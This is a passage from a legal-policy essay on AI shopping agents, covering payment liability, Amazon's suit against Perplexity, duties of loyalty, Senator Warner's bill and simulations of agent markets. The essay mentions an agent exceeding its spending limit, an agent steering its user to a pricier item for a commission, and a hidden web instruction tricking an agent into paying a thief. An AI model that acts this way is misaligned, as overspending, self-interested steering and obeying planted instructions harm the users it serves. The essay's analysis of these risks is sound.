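The bank has to decide who bought the desk. An unauthorized transfer must come from a "person other than the consumer," and the CFPB's definition of "person" covers human beings and organizations but does not list software. If only a program acted, the woman bought the desk herself with a faulty tool, and the bank owes her nothing. She might argue that the exception for a furnished card cannot apply because she gave her card to a program, but that exception matters only if the transfer was otherwise unauthorized.

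Her stronger argument is that the AI company, an organization, used her card beyond its authority. The credit card rules define a person the same way, but the two kinds of card then lead to different questions.

| | She bought the desk with a tool | The AI company bought it with her card |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | She bears $400 | She bears $400 if the company had apparent authority, and otherwise at most $50 |
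| Debit card | She bears $400 | She bears $400 if she furnished the company with access to her account, and otherwise nothing if she reports it in time |

If she paid by credit card, Martin's case suggests that letting the company use the card gave it apparent authority. That might not hold if the shop had received a message limiting the agent to a $200 chair. If she paid by debit card, the message would not help her, because the exception depends on what she gave the company, not on what the shop believed. She could argue that she furnished nothing, since some agents pay without seeing the card. But the CFPB's definition of an access device covers any "other means of access", and permission to use a stored card probably qualifies.

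The rules for both kinds of card also require that she received no benefit, but she has the desk. Her best response would be to return it at once. She will probably bear the $400 cost unless the shop takes the desk back or the AI company compensates her. The company's terms may place all responsibility on users, though the Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may refuse to enforce a disclaimer that is too one-sided.

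Telling the AI company to stop does not protect her from being charged for another desk, because on a debit card the exception ends only when she notifies the bank. If she lowers the limit in the agent's app and assumes the bank knows, she could lose another $400.

If the desk had arrived in pieces, the choice of card would matter far more. With a credit card, she could dispute the charge under the 1974 Act because the shop did not deliver what it had promised. With a debit card, she would have to rely on the card network's rules, because the debit rules cover unauthorized transfers and banking errors but not disputes about goods.

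A spending limit built into the card credential would prevent this loss more reliably than any of these arguments, because the bank would decline the second payment. The limit would not help a consumer who finds a $190 chair ugly if the agent had authority to buy it.

### What banks, card networks and consumer groups want

The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group for banks, agrees that consumers are at risk. Its paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that people may be liable for their agents' mistakes, which could be costly. The paper followed a two-day meeting with regulators, card networks, AI companies and consumer advocates. The association expects no new law soon and thinks government action may be unnecessary. It suggests that the industry write private rules binding AI developers, shops, marketplaces and banks.

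Banks have an interest in this, because customers will call them when an agent goes wrong, and rules that bind AI developers could shift some of the cost to them. Card networks have set a good precedent, though, by voluntarily promising cardholders no liability for unauthorized transactions, which is better than the legal cap, and by letting customers reverse charges in disputes the law does not cover. Benton notes that the promise has exclusions. It also uses the same word, "unauthorized", so it does not help the owner of the desk unless the networks decide that an agent's overspending counts.

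The association also worries that agents looking for the cheapest way to pay may avoid cards altogether. Shops pay for card protections through the fees on each transaction, so a shop might offer $3 off a $150 purchase to an agent that pays in a stablecoin, a digital token tied to a currency. The agent would save its owner $3 but might give up dispute rights worth much more. In September 2026 a coalition of global banks also warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

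The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America took part in the association's meeting, but the meeting's rules kept comments anonymous. The Center has campaigned for years to extend the 1978 Act to people whom scammers trick into sending money themselves. If Congress agreed, the change could also help consumers when a hidden instruction on a web page tricks their agent into paying a thief. Under present law, a bank could argue that the consumer's own tool made the payment. If the thief instead got the card number from the agent and used it later, the transfer would be unauthorized.

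Civil liberties groups have been more visible on the question of whether a shop can refuse to deal with a buyer's agent. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, urged a federal appeals court to rule for the AI company Perplexity against Amazon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) did the same in a brief with the browser maker Mozilla and others.

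### The shop's permission

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant. A user can tell the assistant to find and buy batteries on Amazon, and it works inside the user's own account. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

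Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. The federal act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. On 9 March 2026 a judge in San Francisco granted Amazon an injunction, reasoning that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission regardless of what its users had allowed. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). It set the order aside on 4 August.

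According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the appeals judges traced the messages between the computers. The browser on the user's machine requests a page from Amazon. Perplexity's assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with an instruction, such as where to click, and the browser carries it out. The judges reasoned that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers because its servers never contact Amazon's.

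Amazon replied that the servers were not passive, because they directed the assistant inside password-protected pages. The judges held that the user gains access, with the assistant's help. The act applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Because the act is also a criminal law, the court resolved doubts in the defendant's favor. It was concerned that Amazon's reading could make it a crime to shop with an AI browser.

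The court also considered whom an injunction would harm. Amazon cited the possibility that the assistant would miss the best price or product, but the judges found this evidence weak and abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction would impair consumer choice.

The reasoning is convincing for a law against hacking, but it makes the result depend heavily on how the assistant is built. Suppose another company runs the same assistant in a browser on its own servers. The customer types the same request and receives the same batteries, but this company's machines do contact Amazon's, and Cooley thinks such agents carry a greater legal risk. In 2016 the same court ruled against Power Ventures, whose software sent messages through Facebook with users' consent but against Facebook's wishes.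 The court distinguished that earlier case partly because Power's own systems had communicated with Facebook.

The court also said that it was judging only Amazon's likely success on the evidence so far, and that a more autonomous agent might lead to a different result. It did not decide claims in contract or tort, and in a footnote it left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service.

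On 18 August Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, 2026) and that the judges had ignored precedent. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Meta's agent Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it, and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had accepted as Amazon customers. In the complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of having misled the appeals court. The August ruling rests on which computers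 communicate with Amazon's, so a correction to those facts could matter.

The contract claim has a promising precedent. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that copying public LinkedIn profiles was probably not hacking, but later lost on LinkedIn's user agreement and accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes. The difficulty for Amazon is that its shoppers are the ones who agreed to the conditions, and suing them for buying things would be unattractive. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, points out that the ruling leaves users exposed to such claims. He also sees a danger in the opposite ruling, because people would have to check every website's terms before visiting.

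Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Since 2021, California has required delivery apps to have an agreement with each restaurant, after apps listed restaurants without their consent. The comparison fits an agent that advertises which shops it can buy from better than it fits a browser that goes where its user sends it. According to Constantin, Amazon has also complained that agents bypass its personalized pages. That is a real loss to Amazon, but a shopper may be using an agent to avoid those pages.

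Winning the right to use an agent could leave the shopper liable for what it buys. If the user enters Amazon's store, a bank can argue that the user also bought the desk, and the Ninth Circuit's reading of "whoever" closely resembles payment law's definition of a person. The court confined its ruling to computer access, so no bank can rely on it as binding. A judge deciding who should pay might also care more than the Ninth Circuit did that the agent company's servers chose every click.

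## Whether an intermediary must be loyal to the buyer

An AI agent can stay within its user's budget and still serve the user badly. Suppose a man lets an agent spend up to $200 on an office chair. It finds two that suit him equally well, at $150 and $190, and buys the more expensive one because the shop selling it pays the agent's operator a commission. He authorized the purchase, the chair is sound, and nobody told him anything false. Whether he has a complaint depends on whether the operator owed him loyalty.

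### Honesty, care and loyalty

A duty of honesty forbids misleading the buyer. A duty of care requires reasonable skill, so an operator might breach it if its agent missed the $150 chair by searching only one shop. A duty of loyalty, also called a fiduciary duty, requires the intermediary to put the buyer's interests ahead of its own. Someone who owes it may not profit from the task without the buyer's informed consent, or use the buyer's confidential information against them.

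The English Court of Appeal distinguished carelessness from disloyalty in *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996). A solicitor acting for a lender had wrongly told it that a couple buying a house would have no second mortgage. The court held that he had been careless but not disloyal, because his mistake was an honest oversight. The man with the chair cannot easily tell which happened to him, since he would be charged the same $190 whether the search was sloppy or influenced by a commission.

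Most intermediaries that shoppers deal with owe them honesty but not loyalty. A clerk may recommend the chair with the largest profit margin, and few customers expect the clerk to mention that another shop is cheaper. A catalogue may put its most profitable chair on the cover. A search engine may put advertisers first if it labels the paid results.

### Which intermediaries owe more

Capital Gains Research Bureau sold a newsletter of investment advice to about 5,000 subscribers. On six occasions in 1960 it traded in a stock shortly before publishing a recommendation, then closed its position at a profit once the newsletter had moved the price. It did not tell its subscribers. An ordinary merchant may stock up on a product before praising it, but in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963) the Supreme Court held that an investment adviser is a fiduciary and must disclose such trading.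 The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not have to prove that the firm meant to harm its subscribers or that they had lost money. The Court was concerned that advisers with a stake of their own may shade their advice, perhaps without realizing it.

In 1985 the Supreme Court held that the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 does not cover publishers of genuine newsletters that give every reader the same advice, because fiduciary relationships arise from advice tailored to a particular client. By that reasoning, a magazine that lists the best chairs owes its readers no duty of loyalty, but an AI agent that recommends a chair based on its user's height, bad back and bank balance looks more like an adviser.

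Buyers often assume an intermediary is loyal to them when it has not promised to be. In the early 1980s, the real-estate agent who showed houses to American buyers usually worked for the seller. In an FTC survey, over 70% of buyers thought the agent represented them. States responded by requiring agents to disclose whom they worked for, and agents who owe loyalty to the buyer later became common.

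The UK Supreme Court considered a similar misunderstanding in August 2025, in cases about car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commissions from the lenders. It held that the dealers owed the customers no duty of loyalty, because they were plainly trying to sell cars and had never undertaken to set that interest aside. One customer still recovered a commission of about £1,650 under a statute on unfair credit agreements. The commission was 55% of the total cost of his credit.

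The main question is whether the intermediary undertook to act for the buyer. This is easier to infer if it gave personal advice or had discretion over the buyer's money. Meta announced Muse as a "personal AI agent built for everyone", which sounds like such an undertaking, although an operator may deny it in its terms of service.

### Robo-advisers

Investment advice is the clearest case in which a duty of loyalty carried over to software-based services. Around 2010 companies such as Betterment and Wealthfront began offering robo-advisers, which ask customers about their age, savings and tolerance for risk, then choose and manage a portfolio automatically. In 2017 the SEC's staff confirmed that these companies owe their clients the same fiduciary duty as human advisers. The SEC needed no new statute because the duty falls on the firm rather than on its software.

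The SEC's largest case in this field was against Charles Schwab, which charged no advisory fee for its robo-adviser but kept at least 6% of each portfolio in cash. Schwab's bank lent out the cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. According to the SEC, Schwab's internal analysis showed that the cash would leave clients worse off under most market conditions, but Schwab said in its disclosures that the allocation was based on sound portfolio design. Schwab paid $187 million in 2022 without admitting the findings.

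The Schwab case shows that enforcers can police loyalty in software, because the conflict appeared in the company's planning documents and accounts. It also shows a weakness of the American duty of loyalty, which an adviser can usually satisfy by fully disclosing a conflict and getting the client's informed consent. The SEC therefore objected to how Schwab described the arrangement but did not forbid it.

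### The argument for loyal shopping agents

The law professor Rory Van Loo traces the gap in consumer law to the 1930s and 1940. Congress then gave workers stronger unions and gave investors brokers with access to the stock exchanges and advisers with fiduciary duties. The Wheeler-Lea Act of 1938 covered only dealings between a business and its customer, probably because hardly anyone then shopped on a consumer's behalf. Such intermediaries have since become common, sometimes with bad results. Mortgage brokers, for example, barely existed in 1980 but handled over 65% of the market by 2000. Lenders paid many of them more for loans with higher interest rates, and borrowers trusted them anyway. After the 2007 crisis, more courts began to hold mortgage brokers to a duty of loyalty.

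Van Loo proposes that the law first stop large companies from shutting out tools that help consumers, and then hold those tools to a higher standard than ordinary sellers, including a fiduciary duty for some. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI policy, recommends that both the model's developer and the company offering the agent be fiduciaries, within the limits of the task the user delegated.

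The argument for requiring loyalty to the buyer has three premises. The first is that the user delegates a choice to the intermediary, and often hands over the money to carry it out. This is true of an agent that buys within a monthly budget, but less true when the user must approve each purchase, as ChatGPT Wallet currently requires.

The second premise is opacity. The user can't check whether the agent chose well without repeating the search, which is the work they wanted to avoid. A lawsuit against Honey, a browser tool that looks for coupon codes, alleges that Honey applied worse coupons than it could have because it received kickbacks for them. Few shoppers would test a coupon tool by looking for coupons themselves. The premise is weaker when someone asks for a particular model of headphones, because anyone can compare two prices.

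The third is conflicting pay. If sellers pay the operator, it can earn more when the user gets a worse deal. The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* describes the danger as an agent that is not a "faithful servant" and steers people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less. The CMA adds that personalization could make this steering harder to notice.

If all three premises hold, a duty of honesty protects the user too little because the operator may never say anything false, and a duty of care may not help because the agent can competently serve the wrong party. Disclosing the commission may not be enough either. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were high. When advisers disclosed this incentive, they exaggerated more, and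 the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

The CMA thinks existing UK law already covers much of this, because steering consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to be unlawful. But an enforcer would normally have to show how an agent's steering affected the average consumer's decision. Under a duty of loyalty, the enforcer could start from the fact that the agent took a commission.

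### Senator Warner's bill

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, would make something close to Van Loo's two steps federal law. Websites with more than 50 million American customers would have to give people's outside agents the same terms of access as the people themselves. In return, operators would register with the FTC, and their agents would owe duties to users. An agent could not benefit itself "to the detriment of the user", cause foreseeable harm or depart from the user's reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep records the user could inspect, and use personal data only for the task.

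The $190 chair would probably breach the draft, since the operator gained a commission and the user lost $40. The operator would not be excused if the user had clicked "I agree", because users could not waive these duties. In this respect the draft is stricter than the law that applied to Schwab.

Enforcement would be less strict. The FTC could hold an operator responsible for a pattern of violations by its agent. Apart from that, the operator would have to maintain reasonable measures to prevent violations. An operator certified by an approved independent body would be presumed to comply. Fines could still be large, because the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

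Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it is pending in the Senate Commerce Committee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's own browser and act as the user, which is how Perplexity's assistant shops on Amazon. The bill also leaves open who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions.

### Cost, vagueness and choice

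An operator that gave up commissions to stay loyal to the buyer would have to charge households directly, and some would go without. If an agent spends $3,000 a year for a household and earns a 3% commission, its operator receives $90, so the replacement fee would be about $7.50 a month. Britain banned commissions for financial advisers from the end of 2012, and many advisers then stopped serving people with small savings because those clients would not pay a fee. But households already pay for commissions indirectly, since shops recover them through prices that everyone pays. Software also costs much less to run than an adviser's office, so the British experience probably overstates how many people would lose access.

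Loyalty is also hard to define when the user's wishes are vague. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York", which could lead to a far more expensive booking than the user expected. A court could not name the one hotel a loyal agent would have chosen, but it could ask whether the operator's income depended on the choice. A rule against conflicting pay is much clearer than a duty to find the best option, and Van Loo suggests sellers would help enforce it. A hotel that offers the best price has good reason to complain if an agent keeps sending guests to a competitor that pays the operator.

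Agents run by marketplaces are the hardest case. Amazon's assistant helps customers choose among goods that Amazon sells or earns fees on, and a duty to put the buyer first might require it to recommend a competitor such as Walmart. The UK car-loan judgment suggests a sensible limit on that duty, that a shop's assistant owes no loyalty if customers can plainly see that it works for the shop. This limit is harder to apply when the same company also shops elsewhere for its customers, as Amazon has done with a feature called Buy for Me. Warner's draft lets the FTC set special terms for agents that large platforms run themselves, and lenient terms would put the lightest duties on the companies with the strongest conflicts of interest.

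A final objection is that the user chose the tool. To avoid a subscription fee, some people would accept an agent that favors shops that pay it, and the draft would take away that option where the favoritism costs them money. The objection has some force, since investors may consent to much larger conflicts of interest. But investors' consent is supposed to be informed, and a shopper who never sees the rejected chair cannot know what the free agent costs. One compromise would let users consent to commissions that only affect the choice between equally good offers at the same price, which would have protected the man with the chair.

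### Shopping in character

In *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, the Consumer Federation of America calls AI agents a "dream scenario" for surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set the price each customer pays. Such a seller would most like to know the highest price a customer would accept. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested whether a loyal agent might reveal that price by accident.

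Researchers ran 720 conversations in which a buyer's agent shopped for headphones with a seller's agent that stocked five models, priced from $50 to $400. In half the conversations, the buyer's agent received a description of its user that didn't mention a budget, such as "a graduate student who needs basic headphones for the library." In the other half, it received only a maximum budget and was told to keep it secret. The researchers had assigned each user a top price between $50 and $500. Another AI system then read each conversation and estimated that price.

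With the secret budgets, the estimates barely followed the real figures, averaging $111 for users with $50 to spend and $222 for users with $500. With the descriptions, they averaged $88 for the student and $510 for a serious audiophile, and rose by about a dollar for every extra dollar the user would pay. The agents revealed what their users would pay by how they shopped. An agent acting for the student treated a $40 difference as a concern, while one acting for the audiophile asked about sound formats and did not object to the top price. The estimates were almost as good when the researchers removed all mention of the users' jobs, hobbies and circumstances from the conversations.

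One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played every part, which may have made the buyer's hints unusually easy to read. The top prices were the researchers' guesses about invented people. The seller could discount by at most 10%, so the experiment measured what a seller could learn but not how much buyers would lose.

A duty of loyalty would solve only part of this problem. It would stop an operator from selling the user's description to shops, much as it forbids a house buyer's agent to tell the seller how high the buyer will go. But the simulated agents had no conflict of interest and never stated a figure. They leaked the information by doing what their users wanted, so a privacy instruction gives them nothing specific to withhold. Alavi and Nozari suggest changing the system instead, for example by having an intermediary turn the description into a generic request before it reaches the seller.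 For headphones, an agent could ask every shop for its full price list and compare them privately. A duty of care might eventually require this, but a student with a long day in the library would then lose any useful advice the shop could have given.

### Who keeps the savings

Even a loyal agent may lose some of its value once sellers respond to it. Huang and Xiao simulated this in 30 car-rental markets, each with 200 renters and six rental companies, all played by AI models. The companies charged a low daily rate and made up the difference with a refuelling charge and the pre-selected extra that renters often failed to cancel. Half the renters then received an assistant, and the researchers tracked the spending of 20 of the others to see how this affected people without one. They ran each market once with prices and fees frozen and once with companies free to change them, to isolate the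 sellers' response.

When the rental companies' behavior was held fixed, renters with an assistant that could cancel the extra itself saved $13.70 a day. Once the companies adapted, the saving fell to $8.70. They raised their daily rate by about $4.40 and cut their fees, recovering roughly half of the fee income they had lost. Of the remaining saving, $5 came from lower bills. The other $3.70 came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car and had to take taxis, a problem real travelers may not have.

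Economic theory suggests that people without assistants would pay for this. If a company needs $80 from each renter, it can charge $68 plus a $12 fee that everyone pays. If half the renters learn to avoid the fee, the rate has to rise to $74, and those who still pay the fee pay $86 in total. Using simple rules instead of AI models, the researchers forecast that renters without assistants would pay an extra $3.60 a day. In the full simulation, the extra cost was $0.38, too small to distinguish from zero, partly because some companies dropped the fees for everyone. The result also depended on which AI model ran the rental companies. In one variant with a different model, most of them abandoned fees almost entirely.

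A duty of loyalty could protect the $8.70, because without one, a rental company could pay the assistant's operator to leave the extra in place. It could not recover the $5 a day that disappeared when sellers repriced, since the simulated assistants already worked only for their users. It would not help renters who have no assistant, because the operator owes them nothing. It also would not help an assistant cancel with a company that accepts cancellations only by telephone, so renters would still need a rule requiring the company to provide a simple way to cancel.

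## Which adaptations were slow or failed, and why

Since 2010, Congress has required online sellers of renewing subscriptions to provide a simple way to cancel. The FTC reached its largest settlement under that law, with Amazon, in 2025. One could fairly say the law caught up with subscription traps in either year, so any claim that consumer law adapts quickly or slowly depends on which dates one counts.

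### Eight intervals

The table below shows how long eight adaptations took. Each interval runs from when ordinary buyers began to encounter the practice to the first binding rule that dealt with the problem in at least one place. The first response is the earliest statute, appeal ruling or regulator's action that addressed the problem, even if it left buyers no better off. Start dates marked "about" are estimates.

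| Adaptation | Practice spread | First response | First binding and effective rule | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail-order delivery (US) | 1872 | 1872, mail fraud statute | 1975, Mail Order Rule | 103 years |
| Injuries in self-service shops (US) | about 1935 | 1946, Massachusetts denies a warranty | 1974, Maryland accepts one | about 39 years |
| Self-service contracts (England) | about 1950 | 1953, *Boots* | 1953, *Boots* | about 3 years |
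| Misused credit cards (US) | about 1966 | 1970, $50 cap | 1970, $50 cap | about 4 years |
| Biased airline screens (US) | about 1980 | 1984, display rule | 1984, display rule | about 4 years |
| Paid search (US, then EU) | 1998 | 2002, FTC staff letter | 2022, EU blacklist entry | 24 years |
| Marketplace defects (US) | about 2000 | 2019, first federal appeal rulings | 2020, *Bolger* in California | about 20 years |
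| In-app purchases (US) | about 2011 | 2014, FTC order against Apple | 2014, FTC order against Apple | about 3 years |

Four of the adaptations took three or four years and the other four took 20 years or more, so none took close to the median of 12 years. The median time to the first response was only four years, and the longest was 19.

The end date also depends on how one defines the problem. In 1872 Congress dealt with mail-order sellers who took the money and never meant to ship anything, but no federal rule required honest sellers to meet their delivery dates until 1975. Measured from 1872, the lag is zero for theft and 103 years for late delivery. Before 1938 the FTC could protect buyers only as a way of protecting competitors, so someone who thinks it unfair to blame an agency for not using a power it lacked would count from 1938 and get a lag of 37 years for late delivery.

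How long consumers waited for protection depended on where they lived and which company they used. Californians harmed by a marketplace vendor's product waited about 20 years for a liability rule, and Texans are still waiting. EU buyers will have waited about 26 years, because the new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. American search users have only staff letters and the general ban on deception, 28 years after GoTo.com's first auctions. The Apple order bound only Apple, and Amazon's customers waited until 2017 for refunds of their children's in-app purchases.

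The choice of start date can also be slanted. Counting from the first Piggly Wiggly in 1916, rather than from the 1930s, adds almost two decades to the figure in the second row. Critics of the law tend to count from the invention to the last firm's compliance, a longer period than the one defenders tend to use, which runs from the first complaints to the first official letter.

The eight cases are also not a random sample, since each left a record because somebody sued, legislated or wrote to a company. Most new practices need no legal adaptation. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses 2007) notes that the electric can opener required no change in the law. The table therefore shows how long legal trouble lasted in some well-known cases, but not how often a new practice causes it.

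### Four explanations and their exceptions

Bennett Moses, a law professor, sorts the legal problems that follow technological change into four kinds: a new practice may need a special law, it may be unclear how existing rules apply to it, existing rules may cover too much or too little, or a rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true. These categories help explain the table, because a judge can resolve an uncertainty in a single case, but a legislature or an agency has to supply a missing rule about late delivery.

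That suggests **courts and regulators act fast when they can read an old rule to cover an identifiable defendant**. The FTC needed no new statute for in-app purchases, because charging people without their consent was already unfair and Apple was easy to find. Robo-advisers, which the table leaves out, also fit. About seven years after they appeared, SEC staff confirmed that the old fiduciary duty applied to them, and it had arguably bound them from the start.

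Paid search is the exception because the FTC only sent letters in 2002, even though it had a deception rule that seemed to fit and a complaint naming seven companies. The difference seems to be that the loss was harder to measure. A parent with a $2,600 bill for a children's game knows what went wrong, and the FTC can add up such bills. Someone who clicked on an unlabelled advertisement in 2001 probably never found out, and may have been happy with what they bought. An old rule and a known defendant are not enough if nobody can measure the harm. The Australian regulator won decisively against Trivago after experts had analysed its ranking and prices.

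The law seems to adapt slowly when liability depends on a formal category. The question of whether Amazon was a "seller" took two decades to reach the appeal courts, which still disagree. The requirement of a contract between the injured person and the manufacturer lasted for about 120 years after the mail coach case. In both instances, a firm could do nearly everything that caused the harm and still fall outside the category.

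But the law on English self-service also depended on a formal category, the "offer", and the courts answered the question within about three years because hardly anyone lost by the result. Shops could still refuse a sale, shoppers could still change their minds, and the pharmacists' society at least got a clear ruling. American courts took decades when they used the same category to decide who paid for an exploding bottle. So a formal category seems to cause delay mainly when one side profits from it and can keep the question away from judges who might change it. Amazon, for example, moved most of its defect cases into federal court and settled with Heather Oberdorf before Pennsylvania's highest court could rule.

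Adaptations also work badly when **the remedy relies on people reading a disclosure**. Labels on search ads are the clearest example, since users still missed about half the ads eleven years after the FTC's letter.

The remedy for in-app purchases also relied on disclosure, and was probably more effective. Apple had to get a customer's informed consent before charging, so the message appeared at the moment of payment and Apple earned nothing until somebody responded to it. A search engine, by contrast, earns money when users overlook the word "sponsored". Whether a rule requires disclosure or forbids a practice may matter less than whether the firm gains or loses a sale when customers ignore the notice. I infer this from how the two remedies were built, since I know of no before-and-after count of children's purchases.

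Finally, **legislators find it hard to withdraw an early immunity**. Congress protected websites from liability for other people's content in 1996, when online marketplaces were tiny, and that protection still covers commercial listings now that the marketplaces are enormous. The marketplace row shows that judges can sometimes get around the immunity, as they did in the headlamp case and for Angela Bolger, but it still barred Oberdorf's claim about the missing warning.

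In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, published the same year Congress granted websites immunity, Easterbrook (1996) argued that lawmakers are quite likely to assign new legal rights to the wrong party, especially when interest groups dominate the process. He concluded that they should prefer assignments that are easy to reverse. Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, was writing about copyright, but his argument is also a reason to worry about the website immunity, which is hard to reverse because doing so takes an act of Congress and its beneficiaries are rich. The rule against biased airline screens was easier to reverse. It protected travelers, who hardly knew it existed, and it ended in 2004 when the Department of Transportation let it lapse.

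### Who wants the rule

How quickly the law adapts seems to depend on who wants it to. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) explains why. If regulators allow a new technology until somebody proves harm, the people it harms bear the burden of changing the rule. When those people are scattered and each loses a little, they rarely organize, while the few firms that profit do. Experts recognized the health risks of leaded gasoline as early as the 1920s, but industry lobbyists held off regulation for over 50 years. By contrast, Congress responded to deepfakes, which can discredit politicians, about a year after the public first heard of them.

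Most cases in the table fit this pattern. Airlines without their own reservation systems lost passengers because of biased screens and complained loudly. Late mail-order deliveries, unlabelled search results and exploding bottles hurt people who were scattered. The insurance company that sued over the headlamp had the money to do so and a reason to care about future fires. In-app purchases fit less well because the parents were also scattered, but large individual bills and the FTC's readiness to act probably made up for that.

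Organized business has sometimes helped buyers. Historian Edward Balleisen's *Fraud: An American History from Barnum to Madoff* (2017) describes how advertisers and established merchants built the organizations that became the Better Business Bureaus, partly because swindlers were making the public distrust advertising. Business groups are likely to do more against outsiders than against their own members' practices. Mail-order houses, for example, had good reason to want swindlers kept out of the mail but much less reason to want deadlines for their own deliveries.

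### The case for leaving the law alone

The British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This dilemma differs from the "pacing problem", which *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) describes as innovation increasingly outpacing lawmakers. Faster legislatures would solve the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because they still wouldn't know what harm a young technology will do.

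Easterbrook recommended doing very little. The title of his paper comes from a dean who was proud that his law school offered no course on the law of the horse, since students learn more from the general law of contracts and injuries than from cases about horses. Easterbrook said that whatever he knew about computer networks would be out of date within five years, and so would any law he tailored to them. His best evidence was that decades after photocopiers became common, American judges still disagreed about when a researcher could copy an article. He saw no reason to expect better of rules for a technology that was changing much faster.

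*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that people greet a new technology with wonder, then become afraid, then pass laws that age badly. Elevators are one example. Courts applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to them, and this worked much as it had for haystacks. Legislatures added special rules anyway. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. In 1919 New York barred women from starting work as elevator operators before 7 a.m., and some women complained that the real purpose was to give their jobs to men.

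Dickinson's strongest example is the federal hacking statute of 1986, which Congress wrote with intruders into government and financial computers in mind. Ten years later Congress extended it to practically every machine connected to the internet and let private parties sue. As computers spread through workplaces, a literal reading meant that an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy could have broken federal law. The Supreme Court did not narrow the statute until 2021, when it ruled six to three in a case about a police officer who had looked up a license plate for private reasons. Amazon has since used the statute to try to stop people from shopping with Perplexity's browser.

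Dickinson draws partly on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central authority can collect the scattered knowledge needed to write good detailed rules. Dickinson concludes that judges who decide disputes after the facts are known will usually do better than legislators who guess at them. He would let innovation proceed until it demonstrably causes harm.

Dickinson is persuasive about bad special laws but tests general law less strictly. One of the elevator cases Dickinson cites is an 1895 decision in which Wisconsin's highest court rejected a claim against an elevator manufacturer because there was no contract between the two sides. The court was applying a general rule, and judges took several more decades to abandon it. The general ban on deceptive practices that Dickinson considers sufficient for dark patterns is itself a statute, and Congress had to amend it in 1938 before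 it protected buyers directly. The FTC could collect its $1 billion penalty from Amazon over Prime only because Congress had passed a special law about online subscriptions.

### The case for acting early

Busch sees the same dilemma and thinks acting too late is now more dangerous than acting too early. He points to the EU's regulation of platforms, where the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that limits the largest platforms' power over their markets, came only when intervention had become difficult and costly. He fears that lawmakers will repeat this if they wait for agentic shopping to have its "iPhone moment". He also thinks inaction hurts business, since some companies may keep shopping agents out of the EU while it is unclear whether the agents' contracts are valid.

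Two other law professors, Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, go further in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*. They expect shopping agents to become part of the structure of the market, because an agent decides which sellers a shopper hears about. Companies that profit from delay are then likely to block the remedy. Bartholomew and Becher propose standard disclosures about how an agent ranks products, checked by outside auditors; a right to move one's preferences to a competing agent; and an "off button" for purchases that people would rather make themselves, such as gifts. The disclosures would run into the same trouble as search labels if only shoppers read them, but auditors and rival companies might make better use of them.

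The credit card is the best case in the table for acting early. Congress stepped in about four years after banks began mailing out cards by the million, when most Americans had never used one. The law's $50 cap is still in force 56 years later and works for kinds of payment that did not exist in 1970, although on Dickinson's theory a law written for a specific technology should have aged badly. The cap plausibly also helped the industry, since people will carry a card more readily if a thief can cost them only $50.

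In the same field, the 100-mile limit that Congress put on disputes over defective goods in 1974 failed. Like the $50 cap, it was early and specific. But the cap decides who bears a loss regardless of how the theft happened, whereas the 100-mile limit was based on how people shopped in 1974. The Mail Order Rule shows the same contrast. Its duty to ship on time needed no change for the internet, but the FTC had to rewrite its description of how customers place orders.

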